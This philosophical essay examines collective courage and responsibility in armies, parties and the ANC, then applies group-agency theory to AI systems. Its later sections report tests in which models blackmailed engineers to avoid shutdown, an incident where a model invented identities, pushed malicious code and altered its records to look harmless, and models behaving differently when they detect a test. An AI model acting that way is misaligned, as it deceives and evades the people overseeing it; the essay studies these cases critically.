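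The German army of the Second World War is the extreme case. Kenny (2011) reports in *Organizational Weapons* that it executed between 13,000 and 30,000 of its own soldiers for desertion or dishonourable conduct. Late in the war, officers with drawn pistols sent squads to the front and followed attacks to make sure no one turned back. The army kept fighting hard when it had plainly lost. By Aristotle's standard, many of its soldiers were not brave, because they had more reason to fear their officers than the enemy.

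Whether the army was brave is a separate question. De Rooij holds that only the group's motives matter, and on that view the army could be brave even if its soldiers were terrified, just as a person can be brave with shaking legs. But an army that shoots deserters forces some people to bear a danger that others have chosen, so its steadiness mostly shows how firmly the leaders control the rest. The Social Democrats' discipline was different because the members bound by the rule had debated and voted on it that day, and the group excused those in special danger. Such a rule is closer to a promise that a frightened person makes in advance to make it harder to back out.

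Terror may also explain less than it seems to. Kenny points out that the British army punished its soldiers more mildly and held together just as well. He thinks soldiers keep fighting mainly when training, ritual and a belief that everyone shares the danger fairly lead them to see themselves as members of the army. He opens with a story about General Patton, who told a fellow general that losing no officers that day was bad for morale, and that he should put some at the front until a couple were killed.

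### The courage of military units

In 2007 Per Sandin argued, again from French's idea of a decision structure, that a military unit can have virtues such as courage in its own right. Kenny's evidence gives this some support. An older theory held that German soldiers fought on out of loyalty to the few men beside them. Later archival work showed that by the second half of 1944 those small groups had mostly broken up, because losses were enormous and the army had stopped replacing men in the traditional way. Units full of strangers still held their positions, so friendship between particular soldiers was not what kept them there.

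The evidence also complicates Sandin's view, because a unit can be cohesive at one level and not at another. American platoons in Vietnam were often close-knit. Yet between 1970 and 1972 the US Army recorded 363 assaults with explosives on senior officers, and 118 possible ones, and some soldiers avoided the enemy or refused to fight. A study of Confederate troops in the American Civil War found that units with stronger internal bonds were more likely to desert, and that they deserted together. Solidarity helps a group do whatever its members want, which may be to go home, so an explanation of a division's bravery has to include what its members are loyal to.

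### Courage in a bad cause

The Confederate soldiers who stayed were defending slavery, and the German army was defending a regime that was murdering millions of people. It sounds wrong to praise either for courage, but also to deny that a man who charged a machine gun was brave. Philippa Foot suggests in her 1978 essay *Virtues and Vices* that courage is a virtue but does not always operate as one. Just as a poison is still a poison when it does no harm in some settings, a murderer's courage may be real and yet not act as a virtue when he uses it to kill. Hursthouse and Pettigrove are stricter and would say that he has only daring.

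For an individual soldier, I prefer Foot's answer. He may be fighting badly chosen battles for partly good reasons, such as keeping a friend alive, and after the war the same trait may lead him to pull a stranger out of a fire. It makes sense to say he has a good quality that someone has put to bad use.

This is less convincing for an army. An army has fewer ends than a soldier has, and the cause it serves is the main one. The German army of 1944 had no private life in which it might have shown its courage to better effect, and after the war it did not exist. Without the cause, only persistence under fire is left, which Kenny calls cohesion and which carries no praise. A regiment that has served several governments is a harder case, and Foot's answer works again there, because the same traditions may have held the regiment together in both a just war and an unjust one.

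### The ANC's promise

The South African government banned the ANC in 1960, and the movement's armed wing, uMkhonto we Sizwe, began a campaign of sabotage the next year. In November 1980 the ANC's president, Oliver Tambo, handed a declaration to the International Committee of the Red Cross in Geneva. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated abuses by all sides between 1960 and 1994, concluded that the declaration bound the ANC to the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I of 1977. According to the TRC, the ANC should have lodged the declaration with the Swiss government, but its intention mattered more than where it lodged the document.

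The declaration is more guarded than the TRC's reading suggests. In the ICRC's *Declaration of intent by the African National Congress*, the ANC "intends to respect and be guided by" the general principles of humanitarian law, and will "endeavour to respect" the conventions "wherever practically possible". Even if, as Pettit argues, such a pledge gives up the excuse of having changed one's mind, Tambo's wording allowed the ANC to say later that compliance had not been practical.

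Such promises were also fairly common. Ewumbue-Monono (2006) lists several by African movements, including one from the Angolan rebel movement UNITA four months before Tambo's. UNITA went on to fight a war notorious for attacks on civilians. Such a declaration is therefore weak evidence of a group's character, and what the group does when it finds that it has broken the promise is better evidence.

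### The camps and the inquiries

The ANC trained its soldiers in Angola, where its security department also ran a prison camp known as Quatro for suspected spies and dissidents. Early in 1984 many soldiers in Angola mutinied. They wanted to fight in South Africa rather than in Angola's civil war, and they wanted an investigation of the security department. An internal inquiry led by James Stuart reported in March that the unrest came mainly from bad conditions and real grievances rather than from enemy agents. The ANC kept the report secret until the 1990s. After a second mutiny in May 1984, in which several people died, a tribunal had seven mutineers shot. A conference the following year adopted a code of conduct with rules on the treatment of prisoners, but abuse continued.

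After the government lifted the ban on the ANC in 1990, former prisoners told their stories in public. Nelson Mandela appointed an inquiry under the lawyer Thembile Skweyiya, which in 1992 confirmed that guards had tortured prisoners and held them for years without trial. Critics objected that the ANC was investigating itself, so it set up a more independent inquiry under the businessman Sam Motsuenyane, with members from the United States and Zimbabwe. That inquiry reported in 1993 and named some of those responsible. The ANC's executive apologised but did not punish the people named, and called for a truth commission to examine every side.

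The ANC made long submissions to the commission, which included the names of people the ANC had executed in exile. The commission's report, due to be published in October 1998, put most of the blame on the apartheid state and accepted that the ANC's cause was just, but it also found the ANC responsible for torture in the camps and for civilian deaths in some of its attacks. The ANC went to court to stop publication and lost. Mandela, then the country's president, accepted the report despite the ANC's objections.

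French's test is whether an organisation changes its ways once it learns that it has done harm. The ANC's record is mixed. It learned of the abuses in 1984, changed its rules in 1985 without changing enough of its practice, and admitted the abuses in 1992 and 1993. Few rebel movements have investigated themselves so thoroughly, and it takes some courage to publish findings like these just before a country's first free election. But the ANC was less brave about criticism that it had not commissioned and could not control, and in 1998 it tried to suppress an outsider's account of the abuses.

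Mandela's role bears on whether a group can be responsible apart from its members. In 1992 he accepted responsibility for the abuses on behalf of the ANC's leadership. He had been in prison from 1962 to 1990 and could not have ordered, known about or prevented what happened at Quatro, so the apology makes most sense as the ANC's. Ludwig would say that Mandela was a proxy for the individuals who had run the movement in the 1980s. That explains why those leaders who were still there should apologise, but not why the newcomers on the executive should have felt bound to apologise as well.

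South African law fit the individualist account. Several ANC leaders, including Thabo Mbeki, applied to the commission for amnesty together, accepting collective responsibility for what the movement's members had done. The amnesty committee first granted amnesty, but a court set that decision aside, and in 1999 the committee refused the application because the law granted amnesty only to people who described particular acts of their own. The rule made sense for its purpose, because a family can't learn who killed their son from a statement that the whole leadership is responsible.

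### What makes a rebel movement an agent

A political party has conferences and voting rules, but a banned movement may have only couriers and commanders. International law has its own tests of whether an armed group is organised enough to count. Finlay sets them out in *The Perspective of the Rebel* and argues that none of them identifies the rebels who deserve recognition.

| Test | What it asks of rebels | How the ANC fares |
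|---|---|---|
| Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions | Enough organisation, and fighting of enough intensity | Clearly organised; the intensity is debatable |
| Second additional protocol of 1977 | Control of territory | Fails, since it held none in South Africa |
| "Functions" of a fighting force | A chain of command, fixed insignia, respect for the laws of war | Had commanders; its guerrillas seldom wore uniform at home |
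| First additional protocol of 1977 | A people fighting colonial rule, occupation or a racist regime | Passes on its cause, though the apartheid government never accepted the protocol |

The first three tests measure roughly what philosophers look for in a group agent, a structure that can make decisions and get members to carry them out. They don't measure whether the group can respond to moral reasons. Finlay notes that the fascists who rose against the Spanish Republic in 1936 might have met such tests sooner than many rebels with a just cause. Holding territory also seems irrelevant to agency, since the ANC could make decisions in Zambia as well as it could have in Soweto.

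Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, gives conditions that suit a rebel movement better. Members must be committed to abiding by the group's decisions, even if they were pressured into that commitment, and the group must have its own way of reaching those decisions. To be a moral agent, the group must also let members raise moral reasons in its deliberations and have the means to consider them. A group that excludes such reasons is like a psychopath, rational but amoral, and Collins mentions the Nazi party as a possible example.

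The ANC as a whole meets these conditions, since its conference debated how to treat prisoners and adopted a code. Its security department does not, because it refused to listen to criticism, and a soldier who complained about it risked being treated as an enemy agent. A movement can evidently be a moral agent while one part of it works like Collins's psychopath. The movement is then to blame for leaving that part unchecked, much as a person is to blame for not controlling her temper when she has the means to.

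Rebels also claim to act for other people, and Finlay insists that a just cause does not by itself entitle them to do so. Oppressed people may reasonably prefer not to have self-appointed fighters decide which risks are worth taking. This matters for courage because when guerrillas attack, the state may take revenge on villagers who never joined them. The ANC could point to wide support, and it won nearly 63 per cent of the vote in 1994, but it had no lawful way to prove that support during the thirty years it was fighting. The people who would suffer reprisals shared in the ANC's courage to the extent that they supported it, but otherwise its boldness consisted in imposing risks on them that they had not accepted.

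### What each account says of the two cases

The question about the Social Democrats is whether the party was brave on 23 March, while the question about the ANC is whether the movement showed courage in facing up to its own abuses.

| Account | Social Democrats, March 1933 | ANC and its abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summativism | Brave only if most of the deputies were brave people in general, which one vote cannot show | No verdict: guards, mutineers and investigators had little in common |
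| Members in their roles (Cordell) | Brave, because the deputies were brave as deputies | The mutineers who spoke up may have been brave; the guards were not |
| Joint commitment (Fricker) | Brave: they agreed to refuse because it was right, and kept to it | The leaders shared a commitment; the security department did not |
| Group dispositions (Byerly and Byerly) | Brave to a high degree in March, less so in May | Somewhat disposed to admit wrongs, less so when others found them |
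| Organisation (de Rooij) | A good motive, with too little time to show that it was stable | A good motive in the 1985 code, badly built into the camps |
| Imitation (Baddorf and McKay) | A close match: it discussed the danger and went ahead | A partial match, since the code often did not affect what guards did |
| Results | Depends on whether such refusals do good in the long run | Depends on whether the inquiries made later abuse less likely |
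| Individualism (Miller, Ludwig) | The deputies were brave together; "the party" is shorthand | Blame and credit go to particular people |

The accounts mostly agree about the Social Democrats because the members were few, sat in one room, and all did the same thing. Results-based accounts are the exception, because the vote changed nothing that day and whether it did good depends on how far ahead one looks. In a speech printed in the 2023 collection, Frank-Walter Steinmeier says that older members have told him they joined the party because of Wels's speech. But it would be strange if nobody could tell whether the party had been brave until they knew how many people later joined.

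The ANC shows the differences between the accounts more clearly, because it was large and scattered and its parts behaved differently. Accounts that place courage in individual members have to treat the movement as separate parts, which is accurate but doesn't explain why one part set up inquiries into another. Accounts based on organisation can explain this, since a conference, an executive and a series of commissions are features of an organisation. On these accounts, the specific failure was that the ANC had adopted a good rule but no one outside the security department had enough power over the department to enforce it.

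An individualist would reply that this only shows that we should blame the leaders who knew in 1984 and gave no one that power. I find the reply persuasive for the period up to 1985, when a few leaders had the report. It is less persuasive for the apology, because the people who made it had not been there.

### Movements too loose to decide

People who took no orders from the ANC carried out much of the struggle inside South Africa in the 1980s. The United Democratic Front, founded in 1983, brought together hundreds of civic, church and student organisations, and many of those who marched under its name belonged to none of them. Crowds of its supporters killed suspected informers, sometimes by burning them to death with petrol-filled tyres. No one could trace a decision to kill to the Front, so on most theories of group responsibility the Front did not commit the murders.

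*Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) proposes a way to criticise groups like this. Disorganised groups cause many of the worst problems, but the usual theories excuse them because they lack joint knowledge and intentions. The article suggests asking whether such a group is responsible or irresponsible, as we might ask of a person, instead of whether it is responsible *for* something. On this view, responsibility is a virtue, and a loose group that lets harm happen has the vice of irresponsibility.

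The proposal is most plausible for the vice of irresponsibility. A movement can be irresponsible merely because nothing in it stops its supporters from killing people, just as Acme was careless because nothing in it checked for damage. The proposal is less plausible for the virtue, because a responsible movement would have to notice the killings and restrain them, and by the time it could do that reliably it would no longer be disorganised.

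We also call someone irresponsible only if they could have been expected to do better, which is why we do not say it of a toddler who leaves the gate open. If a crowd has no way of thinking, the word seems not to apply to it either. It does apply to the Front, which was not quite a crowd because it had well-known leaders whom its supporters respected. The truth commission found that these leaders had failed to use their political and moral authority to stop the killings, and the leaders accepted political and moral responsibility for what their supporters had done.

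I would call a group with no leaders "irresponsible" only to warn its members that they need to organise. Used as a judgment, the word can easily condemn people who did nothing wrong. Someone who calls "the youth of the townships" irresponsible also condemns the teenager, probably the bravest person there, who stood in front of a suspected informer and told the others to go home.

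## What the debate implies for judging AI systems

Companies, parties and states have both methods for reaching decisions and members who know right from wrong. Philosophers disagree about which of the two makes these groups moral agents. A crowd with no leaders has such members but cannot decide anything. Many AI systems reach decisions by intricate methods, with nobody inside who understands what the decisions mean, so the answer largely settles whether a machine could be a moral agent.

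### From companies to machines

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the definition of an agent that he uses for groups. Both a company and a self-driving car meet it. List thinks agency can run on biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in machines and social hardware in organisations. He also suggests that a company is an AI system with people as its hardware.

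List also uses similar evidence for agency in groups and AI systems. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with whether a machine's written answers could pass for a person's. Dennett's intentional stance serves as a similar test for agency. List expects that whatever passes one kind of test will usually pass a suitable version of the other. He treats passing as a sign of agency, though he does not think agency consists in passing tests.

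Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour that any competent doctor would have found. The developer tested the system properly, the regulator checked the tests, and the staff followed the instructions. We would have blamed a doctor for the error, but nobody here seems to deserve that much blame. This shortfall is called a responsibility gap. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that such gaps are unavoidable because the makers of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do. List thinks unpredictability alone is a poor excuse, and he is surely right, since someone who releases a tiger in a park is to blame for an attack even if they could not predict the victim. But he still thinks gaps can arise when everyone has taken due care.

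List argues that people are responsible for an AI system's conduct only through the parts they play in designing it, operating it or authorising its use. So although people build and run these systems, their shares of responsibility may fall short of the blame we would give a person who did the same thing. Similarly, parents shape a child but are not normally responsible for what she does at forty. For groups, List can cite the impossibility theorem to show that a party's opinions are more than a tally of its members' opinions. He has no such theorem for AI and thinks he needs none, because designers merely cause a machine to have its states, whereas a party's opinions depend entirely on what its members contribute.

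List holds that a machine, like a company, can be responsible only if it has moral judgment, relevant information and control over its choices. He does not treat a responsibility gap as proof that it meets these conditions. He thinks a being needs at least the potential for consciousness to have rights for its own sake, but not to be responsible, so an AI system could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. He did not claim that any system of 2021 qualified as a moral agent, but he saw no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent one from qualifying.

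### A licence for high-stakes machines

List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings such as medicine, finance and war only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility, or if their legal representatives take on full responsibility for what the systems do. He models this rule on his licensing proposal for companies. Either arrangement would have to be backed by money or insurance. Where nobody can build a responsible machine, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm, even if they were not careless, and cannot escape by blaming the algorithm.

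He describes two ways of building moral judgment into a machine. Engineers can write moral rules into it, which makes its conduct easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Or they can train it on many examples of good decisions, which may bring its judgment closer to a human's but makes it harder to verify. The developers of today's language models rely mainly on training, so they face this problem of verification.

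*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, rejects both halves of his rule. A requirement of moral agency could keep useful tools out of hospitals. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a system that made fewer mistakes would save lives even if it understood nothing about morality. Regulators could test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous.

The comment also objects to transferring liability. By definition, a gap arises when no person is fully responsible, so a law that makes one person pay for everything holds her responsible for more than she did. Company directors have at least agreed to answer for their company, but nobody has agreed to answer for a system that keeps changing after its makers have sold it. The comment argues instead for no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

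The point about hospitals does not defeat List's rule, because a useful tool could still get a licence if someone accepted liability for it. The charge of unfairness is also doubtful, since it depends on treating payment as blame. We often make people who profit from a risky activity pay for accidents without blaming them. Someone also has to fund the no-fault scheme. If developers do, it differs little from strict liability with compulsory insurance, and if taxpayers do, developers have less reason to be careful.

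The charge is stronger in war. No compensation seems adequate when an autonomous weapon destroys a village, and it would be unjust to punish an officer as a murderer only so that someone is held responsible. Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, concluded in 2007 that armies should not use such weapons, because doing so would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer.

The comment calls AI that can reason "largely conceptual", which is no longer true. Language models now discuss moral dilemmas at length. But regulators lack a reliable way to tell whether the judgments a system expresses also govern what it does.

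### What a company has and a machine lacks

The most obvious difference between a company and a machine is that a company contains people who already understand moral reasons. Suppose a political party drafts a policy of fining parents whose children miss school, and nothing in its rules mentions illness. A delegate whose son is often in hospital can use the party's procedures to object, but her moral understanding doesn't come from those procedures.

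List concedes in a footnote that a group may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, but he answers that how it manages to respond makes no difference, as long as it does. A functionalist should say this, and it leaves open that a machine could respond in another way. The difference still matters in practice, because the founders of a party can leave gaps in the rules and rely on members to fill them, while the designers of a machine have no members to rely on. Language models complicate this contrast because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument. A model could probably produce the delegate's objection if asked, but it is less certain that it would raise the objection unasked during a task that the objection would spoil.

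Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, finds a deeper difference in where an agent's aims come from. He accepts that a company can be responsible without being conscious, but argues that a machine's design excuses it. Suppose Xavier wants Zoe to suffer. If he only stands ready to block any plan Yusuf makes to spare her, Yusuf may still be to blame for hurting her, because the malice may be his own. But if Xavier secretly implants the malice, so that Yusuf cannot even conceive of leaving her alone, Yusuf is not to blame, even though he does what he wants. Courtenage thinks designers do the same to a machine by giving it its goal and its way of choosing, because otherwise they could not rely on it to do the job.

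Founders design companies, so the argument might also excuse companies. Courtenage replies that a company's will partly consists of its members' wills, which the founders did not design. For example, a board can adopt environmental aims because its directors have come to care about the environment. He thinks manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that it is never total in a company. Developers and users can also change a machine's aims, but they are not parts of the machine.

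Courtenage argues that a machine would still be manipulated even if it could rewrite its own code, because it would judge the changes by standards that came from its original design. But a person who revises her values also judges the revision by values she already holds, and the first of these came from her parents and surroundings. If this does not excuse her from responsibility, it is not a reason to excuse the machine.

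The comparison with manipulation also suits a face-recognition program better than a language model, because a manipulator gets the conduct he wants and developers of language models often do not. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which no developer had intended.

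But the developers' surprise at the blackmail shows only that they were not fully in control of the model, not that the model acted freely. If a hypnotist tries to make a man gentle and accidentally makes him violent, the man is not clearly to blame for the violence.

Courtenage himself leaves an exception for "weak" design. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy, give it a general description of happiness, and leave it to learn the rest. Such a robot might have enough freedom to be responsible, though he does not say how much is enough. Until someone does, we cannot use his argument to determine whether a general-purpose model has enough.

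### Human, institutional and synthetic agents

Toni Erskine, who studies international relations, agrees with List that moral agents need not be human. She also thinks it is a mistake to expect every kind of moral agent to resemble a person. In *AI and the future of IR* (2024), she distinguishes "flesh-and-blood", institutional and synthetic moral agents, and considers the last kind hypothetical.

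| | Human beings | Institutions | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they consist of | A living body | People, with rules, procedures and a culture | Hardware and code |
| Are any of them moral agents? | Most adults | Most states, and many companies and charities | None so far |
| Are they moral patients? | Yes | No, but their members are | No |
| Whom punishment may hurt | The person | The members | People who rely on the system |

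Erskine excludes AI systems from moral agency because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy. To have it, a machine would need to evaluate and revise the code that guides it, and to act for reasons of its own. The US Navy's Phalanx weapon can find, track and fire on a target without human help, but it cannot judge whether it should. A state can make such judgments, since it can review a war it has fought and change its rules before the next one. Erskine does not exclude AI systems for lacking feelings, because she thinks institutions lack them too.

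An agent with reflexive autonomy must be able to choose to break a moral rule. Erskine therefore finds it nearly incoherent to plan a weapon that is both fully autonomous and certain to obey the laws of war. She is right that nobody could guarantee such obedience in advance. But a free agent can still be reliable. Aristotle's virtuous person acts from a firm and unchangeable character, and we do not think a nurse less free because she could never bring herself to torture a patient.

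Erskine's latest statement is firmer about language models. In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) write that such models may seem to deliberate, exercise judgment and reflect on themselves, but do none of these things, because they only predict which symbol is likely to come next. Erskine and Miller worry that political leaders will mistake a prediction for a considered judgment and go to war because of it.

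The worry is reasonable, but the argument about prediction is weak. We cannot tell what a system can do from a description of how it produces its output, just as we cannot conclude from a description of neurons firing that people never deliberate. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the maintainers of a piece of software and invented several identities. It then tried to talk one of them into approving malicious code, and when someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

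It is hard to describe the incident without saying that the model pursued a goal and adapted its plan. This supports the view that such a model is an agent, but not the view that it is a moral agent, because nothing in the report suggests that it considered whether deceiving people was wrong.

### Whether a model can have a good character

A model might behave well for years without being a moral agent, and people would still want to know whether they could count on it. Several accounts of group virtue are useful here because they do not require a mind. On a results-based account, a model is honest if it reliably tells the truth. Baddorf and McKay would ask whether it has a broad and stable disposition that imitates honesty in function and content. De Rooij would also require it to act from a good motive and to have helped form its own character.

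The blackmail tests resemble tests of courage. The model can do wrong and stay in operation, or do right and accept a shutdown, much as an official might have to choose between forging a report and losing his job. It is unclear whether a model has anything to lose. The most we can say, as with a political party, is that a shutdown would frustrate whatever goals it has. But the tests do show whether the model still behaves well when doing so gets in the way of something it is trying to do.

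In experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training this misbehaviour out. Training on cases much like the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits. In Doris's terms, the model had acquired at most a local trait. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though its role in those conversations was quite different from its role in the test. Training on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, also helped.

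This is the best evidence so far that a model's good conduct can carry over from one kind of situation to another. It does not support broad generalisations, because a model that scores near zero on one set of fictional dilemmas may still behave badly elsewhere. The first method's failure on separate audits also suggests that training may change a model's behaviour only in a narrow context. Some methods can produce a fairly broad disposition, but developers cannot assume that a given method has done so.

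Motives are harder to establish. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. They found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which version of the spec the earlier documents had discussed. A developer who looks only at the alignment training therefore cannot tell which values a model has adopted. Traders who deal fairly present the same difficulty, because the honest and the merely prudent act alike until honesty would lose them money.

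On de Rooij's functionalist view, a model has an honest motive if it uses honesty as a standard for accepting some courses of action and rejecting others. Researchers could test for this in settings unlike those used in training. Suppose developers have trained a model not to help managers hide safety defects in written reports. If honesty guides the model, it should also object when a manager asks it to delete a recording of an engineer's warning. A model that doesn't object has learned only about reports. The model should also be willing to help a novelist write a scene in which a manager hides a defect, since refusing would show that it has learned only to avoid a topic.

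Such tests are much easier to run on models than on people or companies. Darley and Batson observed each seminary student once, but a researcher can put the same model through the same dilemma thousands of times, changing the deadline, the language or the rank of the person giving orders. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave accordingly, as officials do when they write minutes with later readers in mind. In both cases, records of ordinary activity, where nothing signals a test, are better evidence than behavior during a test.

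On de Rooij's account, even a model that passed every test would deserve little praise, because other people formed its character, and most of the credit would belong to its developers. The model would closely resemble a real case of Nozick's character-changing machine, except that it did not choose the result. Its honesty could still be a real trait, just as an inherited party rule can keep a party firm.

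### Groups of AI systems

Even if each model has good character, a group of them might not, just as Acme's employees polluted a river through a series of sensible decisions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to tell when several systems have become a single agent. They worry that simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has separately. For example, several systems might combine individually harmless abilities to carry out a cyberattack.

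Their definition concerns behaviour only. An agent is something that responds rationally to a goal. On the standard of rationality they mainly use, its strategy *s* must do at least as well as any alternative *s′*, given how everything else in the situation works, *c*:

E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s′*, *c*]

Here *U* measures how well an outcome serves the goal, and E is the expected value. The condition must hold for every *c*, so an agent has to adjust when its circumstances change. By itself the condition is too easy to meet, because even a stone is perfectly rational if every outcome serves its goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are at least two sets of circumstances in which it would behave differently.

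A group is a collective agent if a simpler model that treats the whole group as one agent correctly captures the causal relationships in the detailed model of its members. One example is actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. One part, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to make its predictions match the actual reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that does.

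Jørgensen and colleagues also use their method to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent. List and Pettit ask a similar question about a party's executive, but they look for coherent opinions, while Gilbert looks for a joint commitment. The behavioural definition might count a shoal of fish avoiding a predator as an agent, though it has neither. That breadth makes the definition useful for safety, because a dangerous group of AI systems may have no procedures to inspect. On this definition, such a group could also be an agent with no means of considering moral reasons, like the rational but amoral organisations that Collins compares to psychopaths, and testing each system's character separately would not reveal this.

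A committee made up of copies of one AI model may be barely more reliable than a single copy. Condorcet's theorem supports trusting larger groups only when the voters' mistakes are independent, and a hundred copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Organisations that mix people and machines

Most AI systems work inside organisations alongside people, so the more pressing question is how they affect the organisation's moral agency. Fourie sorts agents into eight types by whether their agency is moral or legal, whether they are individuals or collectives, and whether they are human. Legal agency here means the ability to create rights and duties by one's own actions, as an adult does by signing a contract. A baby has legal rights but not legal agency.

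| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human individual | Conventional: a competent adult | Conventional: an adult who signs a contract |
| Human collective | Contested: a nation that people blame for a war | Contested: co-authors who answer jointly for a libel |
| Non-human collective | Contested: a company that people blame for a disaster | Conventional: a company that owns property |
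| Non-human individual | Controversial: an AI system that people blame for harm | Controversial: an animal or AI system with legal duties |

The classification allows for an AI system that could be legally liable even though nobody thinks it understands right and wrong. It is less helpful for groups that mix people and AI systems. Fourie counts a collective as human only if it consists of human individuals considered as such, so a bank belongs in the third row whether fifty people or fifty programs assess its loans.

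The difference could be decisive for moral agency. On Courtenage's view, a company is responsible because its members have wills of their own, so a company that replaced its staff with machines would gradually lose the basis of its responsibility. On List's view, the company could remain responsible as long as it still judged its options morally and acted on those judgments. The two views agree about nearly every company today, but they will differ more often as companies automate.

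People can also remain in an organisation and contribute less. South Korean engineers built the Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret, to find and track targets by itself but fire only after an operator enters a password and gives permission. Erskine points out that this safeguard fails if operators approve whatever the machine selects, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. She insists that the operator is still responsible for the shot, but the operator may not feel responsible, and then nobody in the process exercises judgment.

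The same thing can happen to an institution's ability to learn from its mistakes, which Erskine counts among the capacities that make it a moral agent. In 2016 a British inquiry into the invasion of Iraq concluded that war had not been a last resort in March 2003. It could do so because ministers and officials had left records of their reasoning and could answer questions about it. If software had supplied the key assessments and nobody could explain how, an inquiry would have learned what the government decided but much less about why. AI can therefore improve an organisation's forecasts while making the organisation less able to answer for how it uses them.

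Whether a group acts courageously can depend on whether its members treat an AI system's output as evidence or as an instruction. Suppose a party keeps its fuel tax after a bad poll because a program recommended it, and the executive never asked what the party stood to lose. The party would have held firm, but without the understanding of the danger that courage requires. If the executive had used the program's forecast to understand the danger and decided for itself that the tax was worth the risk, the decision could have been brave.

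### Whether talk of AI agency excuses people

Many critics think that discussing AI systems as moral agents helps people who want to avoid responsibility. An article published by AIhub argues that calling a system's functional independence "moral agency" gives people language for deflecting responsibility. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers who wanted legal personhood for robots were trying to absolve themselves. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who let an AI system advise them on war will do the same.

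List replies that legal personhood for companies does not absolve their directors, and that legal personhood for AI would not absolve developers and operators either. They would still answer for how they designed, authorised and used the system. Fourie likewise proposes legal agency for AI only in addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

The reply is logically sound, because blaming one agent does not reduce another's blame, but the practical danger remains. Prosecutors already find it quicker to settle with a company than to try its managers, and a machine would be an even more convenient defendant, since it has no reputation to protect and no lawyer unless someone hires one. Calling machines "agents" is also not the only source of the problem, since the operator of a gun turret can blame the machine even when everyone calls it a tool.

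List's argument at least prevents anyone from using a machine's responsibility to cut short the inquiry into the people involved, because on his account a gap appears only after we have worked out what each designer, owner and operator did. His demand for assets or insurance also helps keep people accountable. When a court fines a company for what its software did, the company's managers and shareholders have a reason to change the software, but a fine on the software alone would affect nobody unless someone had already agreed to pay it.
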